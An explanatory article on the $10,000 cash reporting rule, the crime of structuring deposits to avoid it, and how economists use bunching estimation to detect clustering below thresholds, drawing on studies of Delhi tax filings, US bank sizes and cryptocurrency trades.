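# Bunching of cash deposits below reporting thresholds, and how structuring is detected

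## The $10,000 reporting rule and what counts as structuring

Structuring is the crime of arranging cash transactions so that a bank will not report them to the United States government. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and people who want to avoid the report usually split a larger sum into deposits below that amount. Dividing the deposits among several people or accounts is often called smurfing, though some authors use "structuring" and "smurfing" interchangeably. The reporting duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, writes the detailed rules and receives the reports.

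Splitting deposits can leave patterns in a bank's records. There may be more deposits just below $10,000 than expected, or a single account may show $9,000 deposits on successive days. Economists, bank compliance staff, auditors and courts have all worked with such patterns, though not always to answer the same question.

The record on structuring also interests people who want to regulate artificial intelligence by computing power. Some laws place duties on developers whose training runs exceed a fixed number of arithmetic operations, and a developer might split or disguise a run to stay below that number. Banks and regulators have spent decades looking for the same kind of evasion around the $10,000 threshold.

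### The currency transaction report

Banks report large cash transactions on a form called a currency transaction report, or CTR. The eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, requires every financial institution other than a casino (casinos have their own version of the rule) to report each deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other payment that involves "a transaction in currency of more than $10,000". A deposit of exactly $10,000 therefore triggers no report. This matters when counting deposits near the threshold, because people choose a round sum like $10,000 for all sorts of reasons.

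The $10,000 rule covers only physical cash, because the eCFR defines a transaction in currency as the physical transfer of currency from one person to another. A $50,000 wire or check therefore produces no currency transaction report (CTR). The threshold is lower for certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico, which must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026). Treasury set the general threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, though it was considering an increase in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

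A CTR records a transaction and the name, address and taxpayer identification number of the person who carried it out, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. It is not an accusation. The bank checks the person's identity and files the form electronically with FinCEN, which keeps it in a database that law enforcement agencies can search. Financial institutions filed about 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's search portal in that period, so most people who split a deposit to avoid a CTR are avoiding a form that no investigator would have opened there.

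Under the eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one for reporting if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count together. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day stays below the threshold. Cash deposited at night, over a weekend or on a holiday counts toward the next business day. Treasury added the aggregation requirement in 1987 to deal with customers who were splitting their cash, though some institutions GAO interviewed still found parts of it unclear.

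The arithmetic is easiest to see with one sum, $27,000 in cash, that reaches the banking system in different ways:

| How the $27,000 arrives | Is a CTR due? |
|---|---|
| One deposit | Yes |
| $9,000 at each of three branches of one bank on the same business day | Yes, if the bank knows that one person is behind all three |
| $9,000 at one bank on Friday night, on Saturday and on Monday | Yes, on the same condition, because all three count as Monday's |
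| $9,000 at each of three different banks on the same day | No |
| $9,000 at one bank on each of three business days | No |

### The legal definition of structuring

The ban on structuring covers the gaps that the CTR rule leaves in the last two rows of the table. Under the federal regulation at 31 CFR 1010.100(xx), in the eCFR, a person structures a transaction if, acting alone or with or on behalf of others, they conduct or attempt one or more cash transactions "in any amount", at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days and "in any manner", in order to evade the reporting requirements. The regulation's leading example is breaking a sum of more than $10,000 into smaller sums, but the definition also covers other methods. The transactions need not exceed $10,000 at any one institution on any one day.

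Almost any handling of cash fits the first part of that definition. What separates the crime from ordinary banking is the purpose.

In the last row of the table, $9,000 goes into one account on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. A restaurant owner who takes in about $9,000 in cash a day and deposits it daily has done nothing wrong. Someone who sells a boat for $27,000 in cash and makes the same three deposits so that the bank will not file a CTR has committed a federal crime. No CTR was due in either case, and the boat seller's money was legal. Depositing it all at once would have required only that the seller show identification and the bank file a form.

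Depositing illegal income is not structuring unless the depositor intends to evade the reporting rule. A drug dealer who deposits $9,000 a day because that is the day's income, with no thought of any report, has not structured, though the dealer has broken other laws.

FinCEN makes the point about lawful money to bank customers directly. In FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a pamphlet that FinCEN (2009) issued for banks to hand out, the bureau describes four cases of structuring:

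- A man sells his truck for $15,000, deposits $7,500 with one bank employee in the morning and takes the other $7,500 to a different employee later that day.
- A woman who needs $18,000 in cash for her wood-carving business cashes a $9,000 check on Monday and another on Tuesday.
- A married couple divide $15,000 from the sale of a vehicle into deposits of $8,000, $1,500 and $5,500, and put the last of these into a sister's account.
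- A man with $24,000 from illegal activities buys wire transfers with cash in steps of $6,000, sometimes skipping a day.

Only the last of the four has money from crime. The truck seller's case also shows that structuring is illegal even if it fails. He makes his two deposits on the same day at the same institution, so the bank must file a CTR if it connects them, but he has still broken the law by trying to avoid the report.

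Structuring is banned by 31 U.S.C. 5324, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Under this law, a person may not, "for the purpose of evading" a report, cause a bank not to file, cause a bank to file a report with a material omission or misstatement, or structure a transaction (or help or try to). The maximum prison term is five years, or ten if the person was violating another federal law at the same time or structured as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. Structuring is therefore a crime even when the money was legally earned, though the source of the money can affect the sentence.

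How much a defendant must know to be guilty of structuring was once disputed. Congress banned structuring in 1986, after several federal appeals courts had declined to treat splitting transactions as a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived section of its manual for prosecutors. The penalty provision then applied to a person "willfully violating" the ban. In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1994) held that this wording required prosecutors to show that a defendant knew structuring was illegal, as well as that the defendant knew about the bank's duty to report and set out to get around it.

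After the decision, the U.S. Department of Justice had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence on whether defendants knew the law, evidence they had not needed before. People already convicted began petitioning the courts. Congress responded within the year by deleting the willfulness requirement, effective September 23, 1994. Since then, according to the department's *Sample Instruction* for juries, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the report. In practice the defendant must still have known about the report, but not knowing that evading it was a crime is no defence.

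### Suspicious activity reports and alert thresholds

A single $9,000 deposit does not require a currency transaction report (CTR). If a bank suspects a customer is splitting up cash deposits, it files a different form with the government, the suspicious activity report (SAR).

Under the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file a SAR when a transaction involves or adds up to at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the transaction makes no sense for that customer, or that the customer designed it to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements, as in structuring. A bank may also report transactions below $5,000. It normally has 30 days to file after it first detects the relevant facts, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. Nobody at the bank may tell the customer that the report exists.

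A bank files a CTR whenever the cash exceeds $10,000, whatever it thinks of the customer, while filing a SAR depends on somebody's judgment. The boat seller who splits $27,000 to keep a routine CTR out of a government database may well prompt the bank to file a confidential SAR that names the seller as a suspect.

The standard for filing a suspicious activity report is far lower than the standard for conviction, but deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves meet even the standard for filing, as FinCEN (2025) and four other federal regulators confirmed in joint guidance. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) takes a similar position in its manual for bank examiners. The manual's *Appendix G* says banks should not assume that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday is structuring. They should consider the nature of the transactions, the account's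 history and what else they know about the customer.

Large banks process too many deposits for staff to examine each one this way, so they use software to flag activity for a person to review. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a reply to an institution that had asked about multi-day monitoring, explains that banks and credit unions must have systems capable of detecting structuring both within a day and across several days. The law does not fix the settings for these systems, so each institution chooses its own to suit its products, locations and customers. FinCEN ruled out a "one size fits all" approach.

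There are therefore two kinds of threshold. The reporting threshold of $10,000 is public and fixed in law. An alert threshold is set by each bank for its own monitoring system and kept confidential. For example, a hypothetical bank might review any customer who deposits more than $20,000 over ten days in sums of $10,000 or less. The boat seller's three deposits would trigger an alert under that rule, but not at another bank that set the limit at $30,000. After an alert, an employee still has to decide whether the activity warrants a SAR.

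Customers know the $10,000 reporting threshold, so a cluster of deposits just below it is a plausible sign of evasion. There is little reason to expect a similar cluster below a bank's internal alert threshold, which customers can only guess at unless someone has leaked it or worked it out by trial and error.

### Three questions about the same deposits

People who talk about "detecting structuring" may have any of three questions in mind, and each calls for different evidence.

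One question is whether, across a population of customers, more transactions fall just below $10,000 than would without the reporting rule. To answer it, a researcher needs a large number of transactions and an estimate of what the amounts would look like without the rule. A clear excess would be good evidence that the rule changes behaviour, but it would not identify who is structuring, because some people deposit $9,500 for ordinary reasons. It would also miss a lot of structuring. Of FinCEN's four examples, only the wood-carver's involves sums within $1,000 of the threshold. The couple's deposits and the $6,000 wires are legally structuring too, but they would not add to an excess between $9,000 and $10,000.

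A bank usually wants to know only whether one customer's transactions look like a single sum split into pieces. The useful evidence is the customer's history: amounts, dates, branches, linked accounts, and how much cash the business normally takes in. FFIEC examiners' guidance also describes physical evidence, such as groups of money orders that total less than $10,000 and have consecutive serial numbers, the same handwriting or the same small stamp. These suggest that somebody split the cash before it reached the bank. But a bank can see only its own customers and records, so if the boat seller deposits $9,000 at each of three banks on one day, each bank sees one unremarkable deposit.

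Deposit records are only indirect evidence of whether the customer meant to evade the report. A jury can infer intent from a pattern of deposits, and a sufficiently odd pattern may leave little room for another explanation. More direct evidence would be something like a remark to a teller, a text message, or a customer taking $1,500 back off the counter right after hearing about the form. After *Ratzlaf*, prosecutors lost cases they had expected to win even though the deposit records had not changed, which shows how separate the question of intent is from the other two.

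## How an excess below a threshold is measured

Suppose a bank's records for one year contain 1,300 cash deposits of between $9,000 and $10,000. To tell whether that is an excess, we need to know how many such deposits customers would have made with no reporting rule, which nobody can observe. Economists have the same difficulty when they study whether people hold their incomes down to stay in a lower tax bracket. They use a method called bunching estimation, which infers the unobserved number from amounts farther from the threshold, where the rule should make little difference.

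Emmanuel Saez introduced the method in 2010, using American tax returns. Chetty, Friedman, Olsen and Pistaferri published a version in 2011 that fits a smooth curve to the data, and Raj Chetty's *Estimation of Bunching in Distributions* (2021) provides the program they used. The 2010 and 2011 papers dealt with kinks, which are incomes at which the tax rate on each further dollar changes. Kleven and Waseem's *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013) extended the method to notches, where crossing the line by any amount changes the whole tax bill. The $10,000 rule is more like a notch, since a deposit one cent over the threshold requires the same report as a deposit of $50,000. Kleven's *Bunching* (2016) reviewed the tax studies and the method's spread to other fields.

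### From counts to an estimate

The procedure that Suzuki, in *Bunching Estimation and Its Theoretical and Empirical Progress*, describes for incomes can be applied to cash deposits as follows:

1. Sort the deposits into bins of equal width, say $100, and count the deposits in each. A deposit of exactly $10,000 needs no report, so it belongs in the last bin below the threshold.
2. Choose a window around $10,000 in which the rule could have changed the counts, and set those bins aside.
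3. Fit a polynomial (a smooth curve) to the counts in the remaining bins.
4. Read off the height of the curve inside the window. This is the counterfactual distribution, the estimate of what the bins would hold without the rule.
5. Add up the differences between the actual counts and the curve. The surplus below the threshold is the excess mass and the shortfall above it is the missing mass.
6. Estimate the margin of error with a bootstrap, which means repeating the calculation many times on artificial data.

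The curve in step 3 has the form

cⱼ = β₀ + β₁yⱼ + β₂yⱼ² + … + βₚyⱼᵖ + eⱼ

where cⱼ is the number of deposits in bin j, yⱼ is the amount at the middle of the bin and eⱼ is the gap between the count and the curve. The analyst picks p, the degree of the polynomial, and the computer finds the β values that bring the curve closest to the counts outside the window. For the bootstrap, the computer draws at random from the gaps eⱼ, adds them back to the curve to make a new set of counts, and runs the estimate again. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

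To compare the excess across data sets, researchers divide it by the height of the curve:

b = (observed deposits − expected deposits) ÷ average expected deposits per bin

Both numbers in the brackets refer to the part of the window below the threshold. The result, b, is a number of bins.

At a hypothetical bank, the ten $100 bins between $9,000 and $10,000 hold 1,300 deposits, while the curve predicts 100 in each, or 1,000 in all. The excess mass is 300 deposits. Dividing it by the 100 deposits predicted per bin gives b = 3, so the excess equals what three bins would normally hold. The total is also 30 percent higher than expected. Only the percentage is independent of the bin width. With $50 bins, the curve would predict 50 deposits in each, and b would double to 6 for the same deposits. Just above the threshold, the twelve $100 bins up to $11,200 hold 1,080 deposits, while the curve predicts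 1,200, so the missing mass is 120.

Chance is a poor explanation for an excess of this size. If deposits are independent and the expected count is 1,000, the actual count will differ from it by more than about 62 in only one year in twenty. The bootstrap also accounts for error in the curve caused by scatter in the counts used to fit it, but not for a badly chosen window or degree. There is no purely mechanical way to choose these settings. In the working version of *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) chose them so that the curve looked credible against the data, and planned to check whether other settings changed the answer.

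### When one deposit becomes several

When someone reports a lower income to stay in a lower tax bracket, one observation moves from above the threshold to below it, so the excess mass below the threshold should about equal the missing mass above it. Some researchers build this into their method. In *Red Tape?*, a study of value-added tax in Delhi, Luksic and Mittal (2019) moved the upper edge of the window outward until the two were about equal.

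This does not work for split deposits. Here is how different customers would change the counts at the invented bank:

| Cash in hand | What the customer deposits | Change just above the threshold ($10,000–$11,200) | Change just below it ($9,000–$10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,800 | $9,800, keeping $1,000 at home | −1 | +1 |
| $10,800 | $9,500 and $1,300 | −1 | +1 |
| $10,800 | $5,400 twice | −1 | 0 |
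| $28,500 | $9,500 three times | 0 | +3 |
| $24,000 | $6,000 four times | 0 | 0 |

A sum of $11,200 or less can produce at most one deposit above $9,000, because two would total more than $18,000. The 120 deposits missing from just above the threshold can therefore account for at most 120 of the 300 extra ones. If the curve is right and splitting is the cause, the other 180 came from larger sums. Sixty sums of about $28,500, each split into three deposits, would be enough, and their absence would be hard to notice because cash deposits that large are rare. The excess therefore does not equal the number of customers or split sums. An analyst who kept widening the window to make the missing deposits equal the extra ones would exclude bins needed to fit the curve.

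Pieces of a split deposit that land far below the threshold cause the method to understate the excess. Deposits of $5,400 and $6,000, for example, fall in bins that the analyst assumes the rule has not affected and uses to fit the curve. If there would be 95 deposits per bin without the rule, but these pieces raise the curve to 100, the measured excess is 300 instead of 350.

Splitting also appears in tax data. According to Luksic and Mittal, Onji (2009) found that large firms in Japan posed as several small ones in response to a value-added tax threshold.

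The range above a threshold rarely empties completely, even when people have a strong reason to leave it. In Pakistan, crossing a bracket boundary raised the tax rate on a person's entire income, so someone slightly over the line could take home more by earning less. Kleven and Waseem found that 50 to 80 percent of self-employed people in that position stayed there, and attributed much of this to misunderstanding and inattention. The missing mass can therefore be small even when the threshold matters a good deal to the people who notice it.

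### Round numbers

Some deposits fall in the last bin below the threshold only because $10,000 is a round sum. If a father gives his daughter that much in cash for a wedding and she deposits it, the deposit is counted in that bin even if neither of them has heard of the rule. Deposits also heap at $9,000 and $9,500, to a lesser degree. A polynomial averages over these heaps, so an unusually tall one at $10,000 will look like bunching.

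Amounts can bunch at round numbers even in accurate records. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, found considerable bunching in administrative wage data, where it cannot come from survey respondents rounding their answers. In Pakistan, almost 60 percent of self-employed people reported incomes in whole thousands of rupees. Bunching was stronger at multiples of 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000, and some annual incomes were round only when divided by twelve.

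The Pakistani tax thresholds were also round numbers, so Kleven and Waseem tried two ways of separating the effect of the thresholds from that of rounding. First, they dropped everyone who had reported an exact multiple of a thousand and looked for bunching among the rest. Second, they kept everyone and estimated the effect of rounding from the bunching at similar round numbers that were not tax thresholds. The second method was difficult to use at low incomes, because the most salient round numbers there were all thresholds.

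Neither method carries over easily to cash. Dropping round sums would also drop deposits of exactly $9,000 and $9,500, which a person splitting cash might make. It is also hard to think of a number near $10,000 that is as natural a choice as $10,000 itself.

Researchers can still use placebo thresholds, amounts with no legal significance. Alvero (2022), in *Three Essays in Financial Economics*, suggests estimating the bunching at several similar round numbers and subtracting the average from the estimate at the real threshold. If the invented bank had an average excess of one bin at its placebo thresholds, the adjusted figure at $10,000 would be two bins instead of three. But splitting can affect the placebos too. A customer who splits a $20,000 deposit removes it from the heap at that amount, and one who deposits $15,000 in three equal parts adds to the heap at $5,000.

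A more direct way to account for roundness is to compare the same amount before and after a threshold takes effect, because the number is equally round in both periods. Alvero did this for the size of American banks. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed additional rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and further ones above $50 billion. The table shows the ratio of banks slightly above each size to banks slightly below it. A low ratio is a sign that banks are staying below the threshold.

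| Bank assets | Threshold in the Act? | Ratio before the Act | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Yes | 1.091 | 0.421 |
| $20 billion | No | 1.182 | 0.895 |
| $30 billion | No | 1.444 | 1.240 |
| $40 billion | No | 0.833 | 1.045 |
| $50 billion | Yes | 0.710 | 0.458 |

The ratio at $10 billion fell by 61 percent, far more than at any of the placebo sizes. The evidence at $50 billion is weaker because the ratio there fell by 35 percent, compared with 24 percent at $20 billion, where no rule had changed. The $50 billion ratio was also already low before the Act. Someone with only the later data might have attributed the whole imbalance to regulation.

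A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes that affected the same amounts at the same time. It is also hard to make for cash, because Treasury has kept the general threshold at $10,000 since 1972. Inflation has changed what $10,000 buys, but too gradually to create a clear before and after.

The remaining option is to compare places with and without the rule over the same period. This accounts for inflation, recessions and anything else that affects both places equally, but not for differences in local habits, such as how many businesses take cash and which sums people like to deposit. Customers might also carry their cash to the place without the rule, which would change the counts in both. The $1,000 threshold for certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico might permit such a comparison, though those businesses are not banks and their customers may behave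 differently.

### Delhi's tax filing thresholds

Delhi is an unusually clear case because its government removed thresholds in two stages. How often a firm had to file value-added tax returns depended on the turnover it had declared the year before. Firms below 1 million rupees (about $15,000) filed once a year, those between 1 and 5 million twice a year, those between 5 and 50 million every quarter, and larger firms every month. All three thresholds applied in the financial years 2010/11 and 2011/12. The government dropped the two lower ones in 2012/13 and the last one in 2013/14, when every firm began filing quarterly.

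Luksic and Mittal had the tax returns for five years. They sorted firms by annual turnover into bins of 30,000 rupees around the two lower thresholds and 300,000 rupees around the highest, chose the lower edge of each window by eye, and fitted a fourth-degree polynomial to the rest. Their estimates, in bins, were:

| Threshold | 2010/11 | 2011/12 | 2012/13 | 2013/14 and 2014/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
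| 1 million rupees | 0.5 | 0.28 | No bunching | No bunching |
| 5 million rupees | 0.34 | 0.43 | No bunching | No bunching |
| 50 million rupees | 2.6 | 2.98 | 1.87 | No bunching |

The year 2012/13 is the most informative. Firms stopped bunching at the two thresholds that had been removed but continued at the one that remained, so a general change in how Delhi's firms reported their turnover is unlikely to explain the drop. A preference for round numbers is also unlikely to explain the earlier bunching, since it would have kept firms bunching at 1 million after that threshold was removed. Firms that bunched in the last year of each threshold gained nothing by it, because the following year's filing no longer depended on their turnover. Presumably they did not know that the rule was about to change.

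Luksic and Mittal give no standard errors, which matters for an estimate as small as 0.28 bins. They had no comparison region, and they judge the absence of bunching in later years from graphs. Despite these gaps, the sequence of changes makes it hard to believe that the thresholds had no effect.

The bins at the highest threshold, 50 million rupees, are ten times as wide as those at the lowest, so estimates counted in bins can't be compared directly. In 2010/11 the excess of 0.5 bins at the lowest threshold corresponds to 15,000 rupees, or 1.5 percent of the threshold, while 2.6 bins at the highest corresponds to 780,000 rupees, or about 1.6 percent. The two responses were nearly the same in proportion to turnover, although Luksic and Mittal take the much higher figures at 50 million rupees as a sign that frequent filing costs larger firms more.

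Some firms seem to have stayed under the threshold by shifting sales into the next year. Firms just below 50 million rupees reported less than those just above it in the last quarter of the year, then more in the first quarter of the next, much as a customer might hold back some cash until tomorrow. The later gain was smaller than the earlier shortfall, so firms probably left some turnover unreported. It is more reasonable to assume that the excess mass below the threshold equals the missing mass above it for the Delhi firms than for split deposits, because each firm still counts once in the data, while a split deposit counts more than once.

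### Doubts about the curve, and fuzzy bunching

Every estimate of this kind depends on the height of the curve inside the window, where the analyst has excluded the data. The best-known criticism comes from Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, which first circulated as *The Bunching Estimator Cannot Identify the Taxable Income Elasticity*. They argue, in Alvero's summary, that bunching cannot show how far people moved if the counterfactual distribution could have any shape. A large excess might come from a few people moving a long way or from many people who were already close to the threshold.

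Blomquist and colleagues asked how strongly people respond to taxes, which is a more ambitious question than whether there is an excess, but the simpler question has a version of the same problem. If the invented bank serves a street of restaurants that each take in about $9,500 a week, the 300 extra deposits would be there with or without the reporting rule. A polynomial fitted to the bins on either side would not predict them, even with a higher degree, because those bins don't contain the necessary information. Alvero notes that researchers who have data from before the rule can use that distribution as the counterfactual instead of assuming a shape. This is a good reason to prefer before-and-after evidence where it exists.

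Noise also makes the excess harder to measure. A taxpayer can often report income exactly at the threshold, but a bank aiming for $10 billion in assets will miss because its customers move money in and out. The spike then spreads out, so a narrow window leaves out some of the excess, and a wide one includes amounts where the counts fall below the curve.

Alvero's alternative, fuzzy bunching, uses the cumulative distribution, the share of observations at or below each amount. Bunching moves observations from above the threshold to below it, which raises the cumulative share near the threshold. On a graph, the actual line bulges above the line expected without bunching.

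The area of the bulge gives the distance that people moved. Suppose that everyone within a distance D above the threshold moves down to it, and that the counterfactual density there (the share of observations per unit of distance) is a constant f. The bulge is then a triangle. Its height is f × D, the share of observations that moved, and its base is D, so its area is A = ½ × f × D². Rearranging gives

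D = √(2A ÷ f)

Noise makes the triangle lower and wider but barely changes its area. The method also needs no bins, which helps when there are few observations.

Alvero tested both methods on simulated banks whose true response was known. With no noise, the ordinary method recovered 100 percent of the true distance and the fuzzy method 104 percent. With noise of 4 percent in bank size, the ordinary method recovered 63 percent and the fuzzy method 98 percent. Doubling the bin width raised the ordinary estimate to 77 percent, while fixing a narrow window by hand cut it to 16 percent, so the estimate could depend more on the researcher's settings than on the banks' behaviour. On real data around the $10 billion threshold, the fuzzy method gave a distance of about 10 percent of a bank's assets, in line with a separate estimate from a full statistical model. The ordinary method gave 1 to 3 percent.

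Banks record cash deposits to the cent, but the excess below the threshold can still be spread out, because customers who split cash may settle on $9,900, $9,500 or $8,000. The cumulative distribution would help an analyst see the excess without first choosing a narrow window. The bulge is harder to convert into a distance, because it forms a triangle only if each deposit that disappears above the threshold reappears once below it. When $28,500 is split into three deposits of $9,500, the total number of deposits grows and the two lines no longer meet on either side of the bulge. The formula would then also need an assumption about how many deposits people split their cash into, which deposit amounts alone do not provide.

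## What transaction records show

No published study or official analysis appears to show how American cash deposits are distributed around $10,000. Banks rarely let outsiders see the amounts of individual deposits. Deposits may well cluster just below that amount, but the evidence for this comes from court cases, suspicious activity reports (SARs), and studies of other thresholds.

### Cash deposits near $10,000

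The government's currency transaction reports (CTRs) cannot settle whether cash deposits bunch just below $10,000. GAO analysed ten years of CTRs, but the database leaves out customers who deposited only $9,500 in a day. At best it could show a shortfall just above $10,000, which would be hard to interpret because the total on a CTR may combine several deposits. Records from before the rule would not help much either. GAO calculates that the 1972 threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation, so customers in 1972 presumably deposited $10,000 in cash far less often than customers do now.

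Court cases give the amounts people structured. FinCEN's *Structuring and Tax Charges* describes the operator of a charity who structured more than $1 million through over a hundred cash transactions of less than $10,000 each, sometimes at several branches on one day. It takes at least 101 such transactions to reach $1 million, so if he made only slightly more than a hundred, most of them were close to the threshold. Investigators found him by reviewing reports that banks had filed, so a collection of such cases would show how people who were caught split their cash but would leave out anyone whose deposits looked ordinary.

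*What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) uses suspicious activity reports (SARs) to study what criminals did with cash when the pandemic closed restaurants and casinos. It describes structuring as easy for banks' software to spot, but SARs depend on what banks look for as well as on what customers do.

Two studies have looked for bunching in transaction amounts at thresholds meant to catch money laundering, one using cryptocurrency trades and the other using records from a Danish bank.

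### Cryptocurrency trades below a screening threshold

People use cryptocurrency exchanges to trade Bitcoin and similar currencies for dollars, euros or yen. Unlike banks, many exchanges publish the size and time of every trade in a form that software can read. *How strong are international standards in practice* (Nershi, 2025) used this data to study an international rule. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, called on exchanges to check the identity of customers who make transactions of 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Its members agreed to put this into law within a year.

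Customers go through the free check once and can then trade any amount, so those who have passed it gain nothing by staying below 1,000. Any bunching should therefore come from customers who have not been checked and prefer not to be.

Countries applied the standard differently, which gave Nershi three groups to compare:

| Rule in July 2020 | Where the exchanges were | Expected just below 1,000 |
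|---|---|---|
| Check customers at 1,000 dollars, 1,000 euros or 100,000 yen | British Virgin Islands (from July 10), Estonia, Japan, Netherlands, United Kingdom | Excess |
| Check every customer | Australia, United States | No excess |
| No rule yet | India, South Korea, Turkey, and two exchanges of unknown location | No excess |

From July 1 to September 3, 2020, Nershi's servers queried the exchanges every 15 to 150 seconds. They collected 150 million trades of Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two most traded cryptocurrencies, from 66 exchanges in 12 countries. Nershi then dropped combinations with few trades and exchanges whose data looked fake. The final sample had 22 exchanges, although Nershi gives 27 elsewhere. Each record contains a time, a quantity and a price but does not identify the customer.

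Nershi used ordinary bunching estimation, counting trades in bins of 10 dollars or euros between 750 and 1,250 and fitting a third-degree polynomial to the counts in all but the ten bins just below the threshold. Nershi repeated the procedure at 500 and 1,500 as a placebo test.

Rounding is less likely to be mistaken for bunching here than in cash deposits, where the cluster at exactly $10,000 falls below the reporting threshold. A trade of exactly $1,000 requires a check, so the cluster at that amount falls above the threshold and makes bunching harder to find. On exchanges that checked everyone, there were significantly fewer Ethereum trades than expected just below $1,000, which Nershi attributes to customers rounding up.

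Nershi also fitted the curve to all the bins above the threshold, as though the rule had not affected them, which may have made the excess look larger. If customers had moved trades from those bins to below the threshold, the counts above it would be too low, and so would a curve fitted to them. There was no obvious upper limit for a range of bins to exclude, because customers can easily split a cryptocurrency trade of almost any size.

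On exchanges that checked customers at the threshold, Nershi found a significant excess in five of six combinations of cryptocurrency and currency. The exception was Ethereum traded for yen, which showed no excess at the real threshold but showed one at both placebo thresholds. Exchanges with no rule and those that checked everyone showed no significant excess below 1,000.

In those last two groups, Nershi's placebo tests showed a significant excess below $500, for Bitcoin and Ethereum trades on unregulated exchanges and for Bitcoin trades on exchanges that checked everyone. Nershi attributes this to the larger number of small trades on these exchanges. But more small trades should raise the fitted curve along with the counts, so this doesn't fully explain an excess above the curve. The polynomial may fit badly in that range. Since the method can produce a significant result where no rule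 exists, the contrast between the groups is better evidence than any one estimate.

### How large the excess was

Nershi illustrates the method with Coinmetro, an Estonian exchange where the estimate for Bitcoin was 58.80, with a standard error of 8.36. Nershi takes this to mean that there were nearly 59 times more trades below the threshold than predicted. The formula in the same paper implies a much smaller number. Like the b calculated earlier for the invented bank, 58.8 is a number of bins. The window held ten, which gives

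58.8 ÷ 10 = 5.88

The excess was therefore about six times the expected count and the total about seven times, which is still a very large response but far below 59 times.

The same adjustment reduces the main estimates. Most of the significant ones were between two and three, which Nershi describes as two to three times more trades than expected. Spread over ten bins, they mean 20 to 30 percent more trades than expected. The largest estimate, for Bitcoin traded for yen, was about eight, or 80 percent more.

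The dollar values in the paper fit this smaller reading. Over the two months, the excess was worth between $8.6 million and $246.8 million for Bitcoin, depending on the currency, and between $3.2 million and $35.4 million for Ethereum. About 2.4 million Bitcoin-to-yen trades fell in the range around the threshold. If the curve was roughly flat and the average trade below the threshold was worth $900, an excess equal to eight bins' worth of expected trades would be about 335,000 trades, worth $300 million. If customers had made eight times the expected number of trades in all ten bins, the excess would have been about 1.4 million trades, worth nearly $1.3 billion.

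The results also depend on the window. As a check, Nershi repeated the estimates with only the seven bins closest to the threshold:

| Trades | Exchanges | Excess in bins (standard error) | Excess as a share of the expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin to dollars | 2 | 1.66 (0.57) | 24% |
| Bitcoin to euros | 1 | 0.52 (0.56) | 7%, not significant |
| Bitcoin to yen | 4 | 6.71 (1.51) | 96% |
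| Ethereum to dollars | 2 | 2.45 (0.47) | 35% |
| Ethereum to euros | 2 | 1.13 (0.36) | 16% |
| Ethereum to yen | 3 | −1.11 (0.76) | −16%, not significant |

Nershi considers these results similar to the main ones, and most are, but the excess in Bitcoin-to-euro trades is no longer significant, even though that row contains 1.2 million trades. With this window, the same trades show a small but significant excess below the placebo threshold of 500 euros.

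Each row also comes from no more than four exchanges. Even with millions of trades, the standard errors do not measure how much the answer would change with different exchanges.

### The new rule in the British Virgin Islands

The regulator in the British Virgin Islands issued its guidance on July 10, 2020, nine days after Nershi's data begins, so Nershi could compare trades before and after it. Nershi measured what share of trades between $750 and $1,250 fell just below $1,000 each day, then compared the change in that share with the change on unregulated exchanges over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences.

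After the guidance, the share of trades in the last $10 below the threshold rose by 7.6 percentage points for Bitcoin and 3.4 for Ethereum, relative to the unregulated exchanges. These are large changes, since each $10 bin would hold only 2 percent of trades if they were spread evenly. Across the last five bins, the total rise was about 9 points for Bitcoin and 5.5 for Ethereum, so most of the increase was within $10 of the threshold. Nershi found no significant change just below $500 or $1,500.

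Nershi does not treat this test as definitive. Nine days are too few to show whether the two groups of exchanges were moving in parallel beforehand, and the guidance set no date by which exchanges had to start checking customers.

However, when Nershi ran ordinary bunching estimates on the same exchanges, the excess below $1,000 did not grow after the guidance. It went from 3.7 bins to 3.1 for Bitcoin and from 3.5 to 2.7 for Ethereum. Nershi suggests that Bitcoin traders may have anticipated the rule, and reports that the early Ethereum estimate, based on about 4,200 trades, was not significant. A significant excess below $500 also disappeared after the guidance, so the mix of trades was changing in other ways too. Perhaps customers who already traded in the $900s moved closer to $1,000. That would fit both sets of numbers, but it is weaker evidence of evasion than a move from above $1,000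 to below it.

The before-and-after test involved only two exchanges. They appear to be the same two that supplied the dollar rows in the table above, because no other place in the sample checked customers at a dollar threshold. The test is therefore not fully independent of the main result.

### What changed since the 2020 draft

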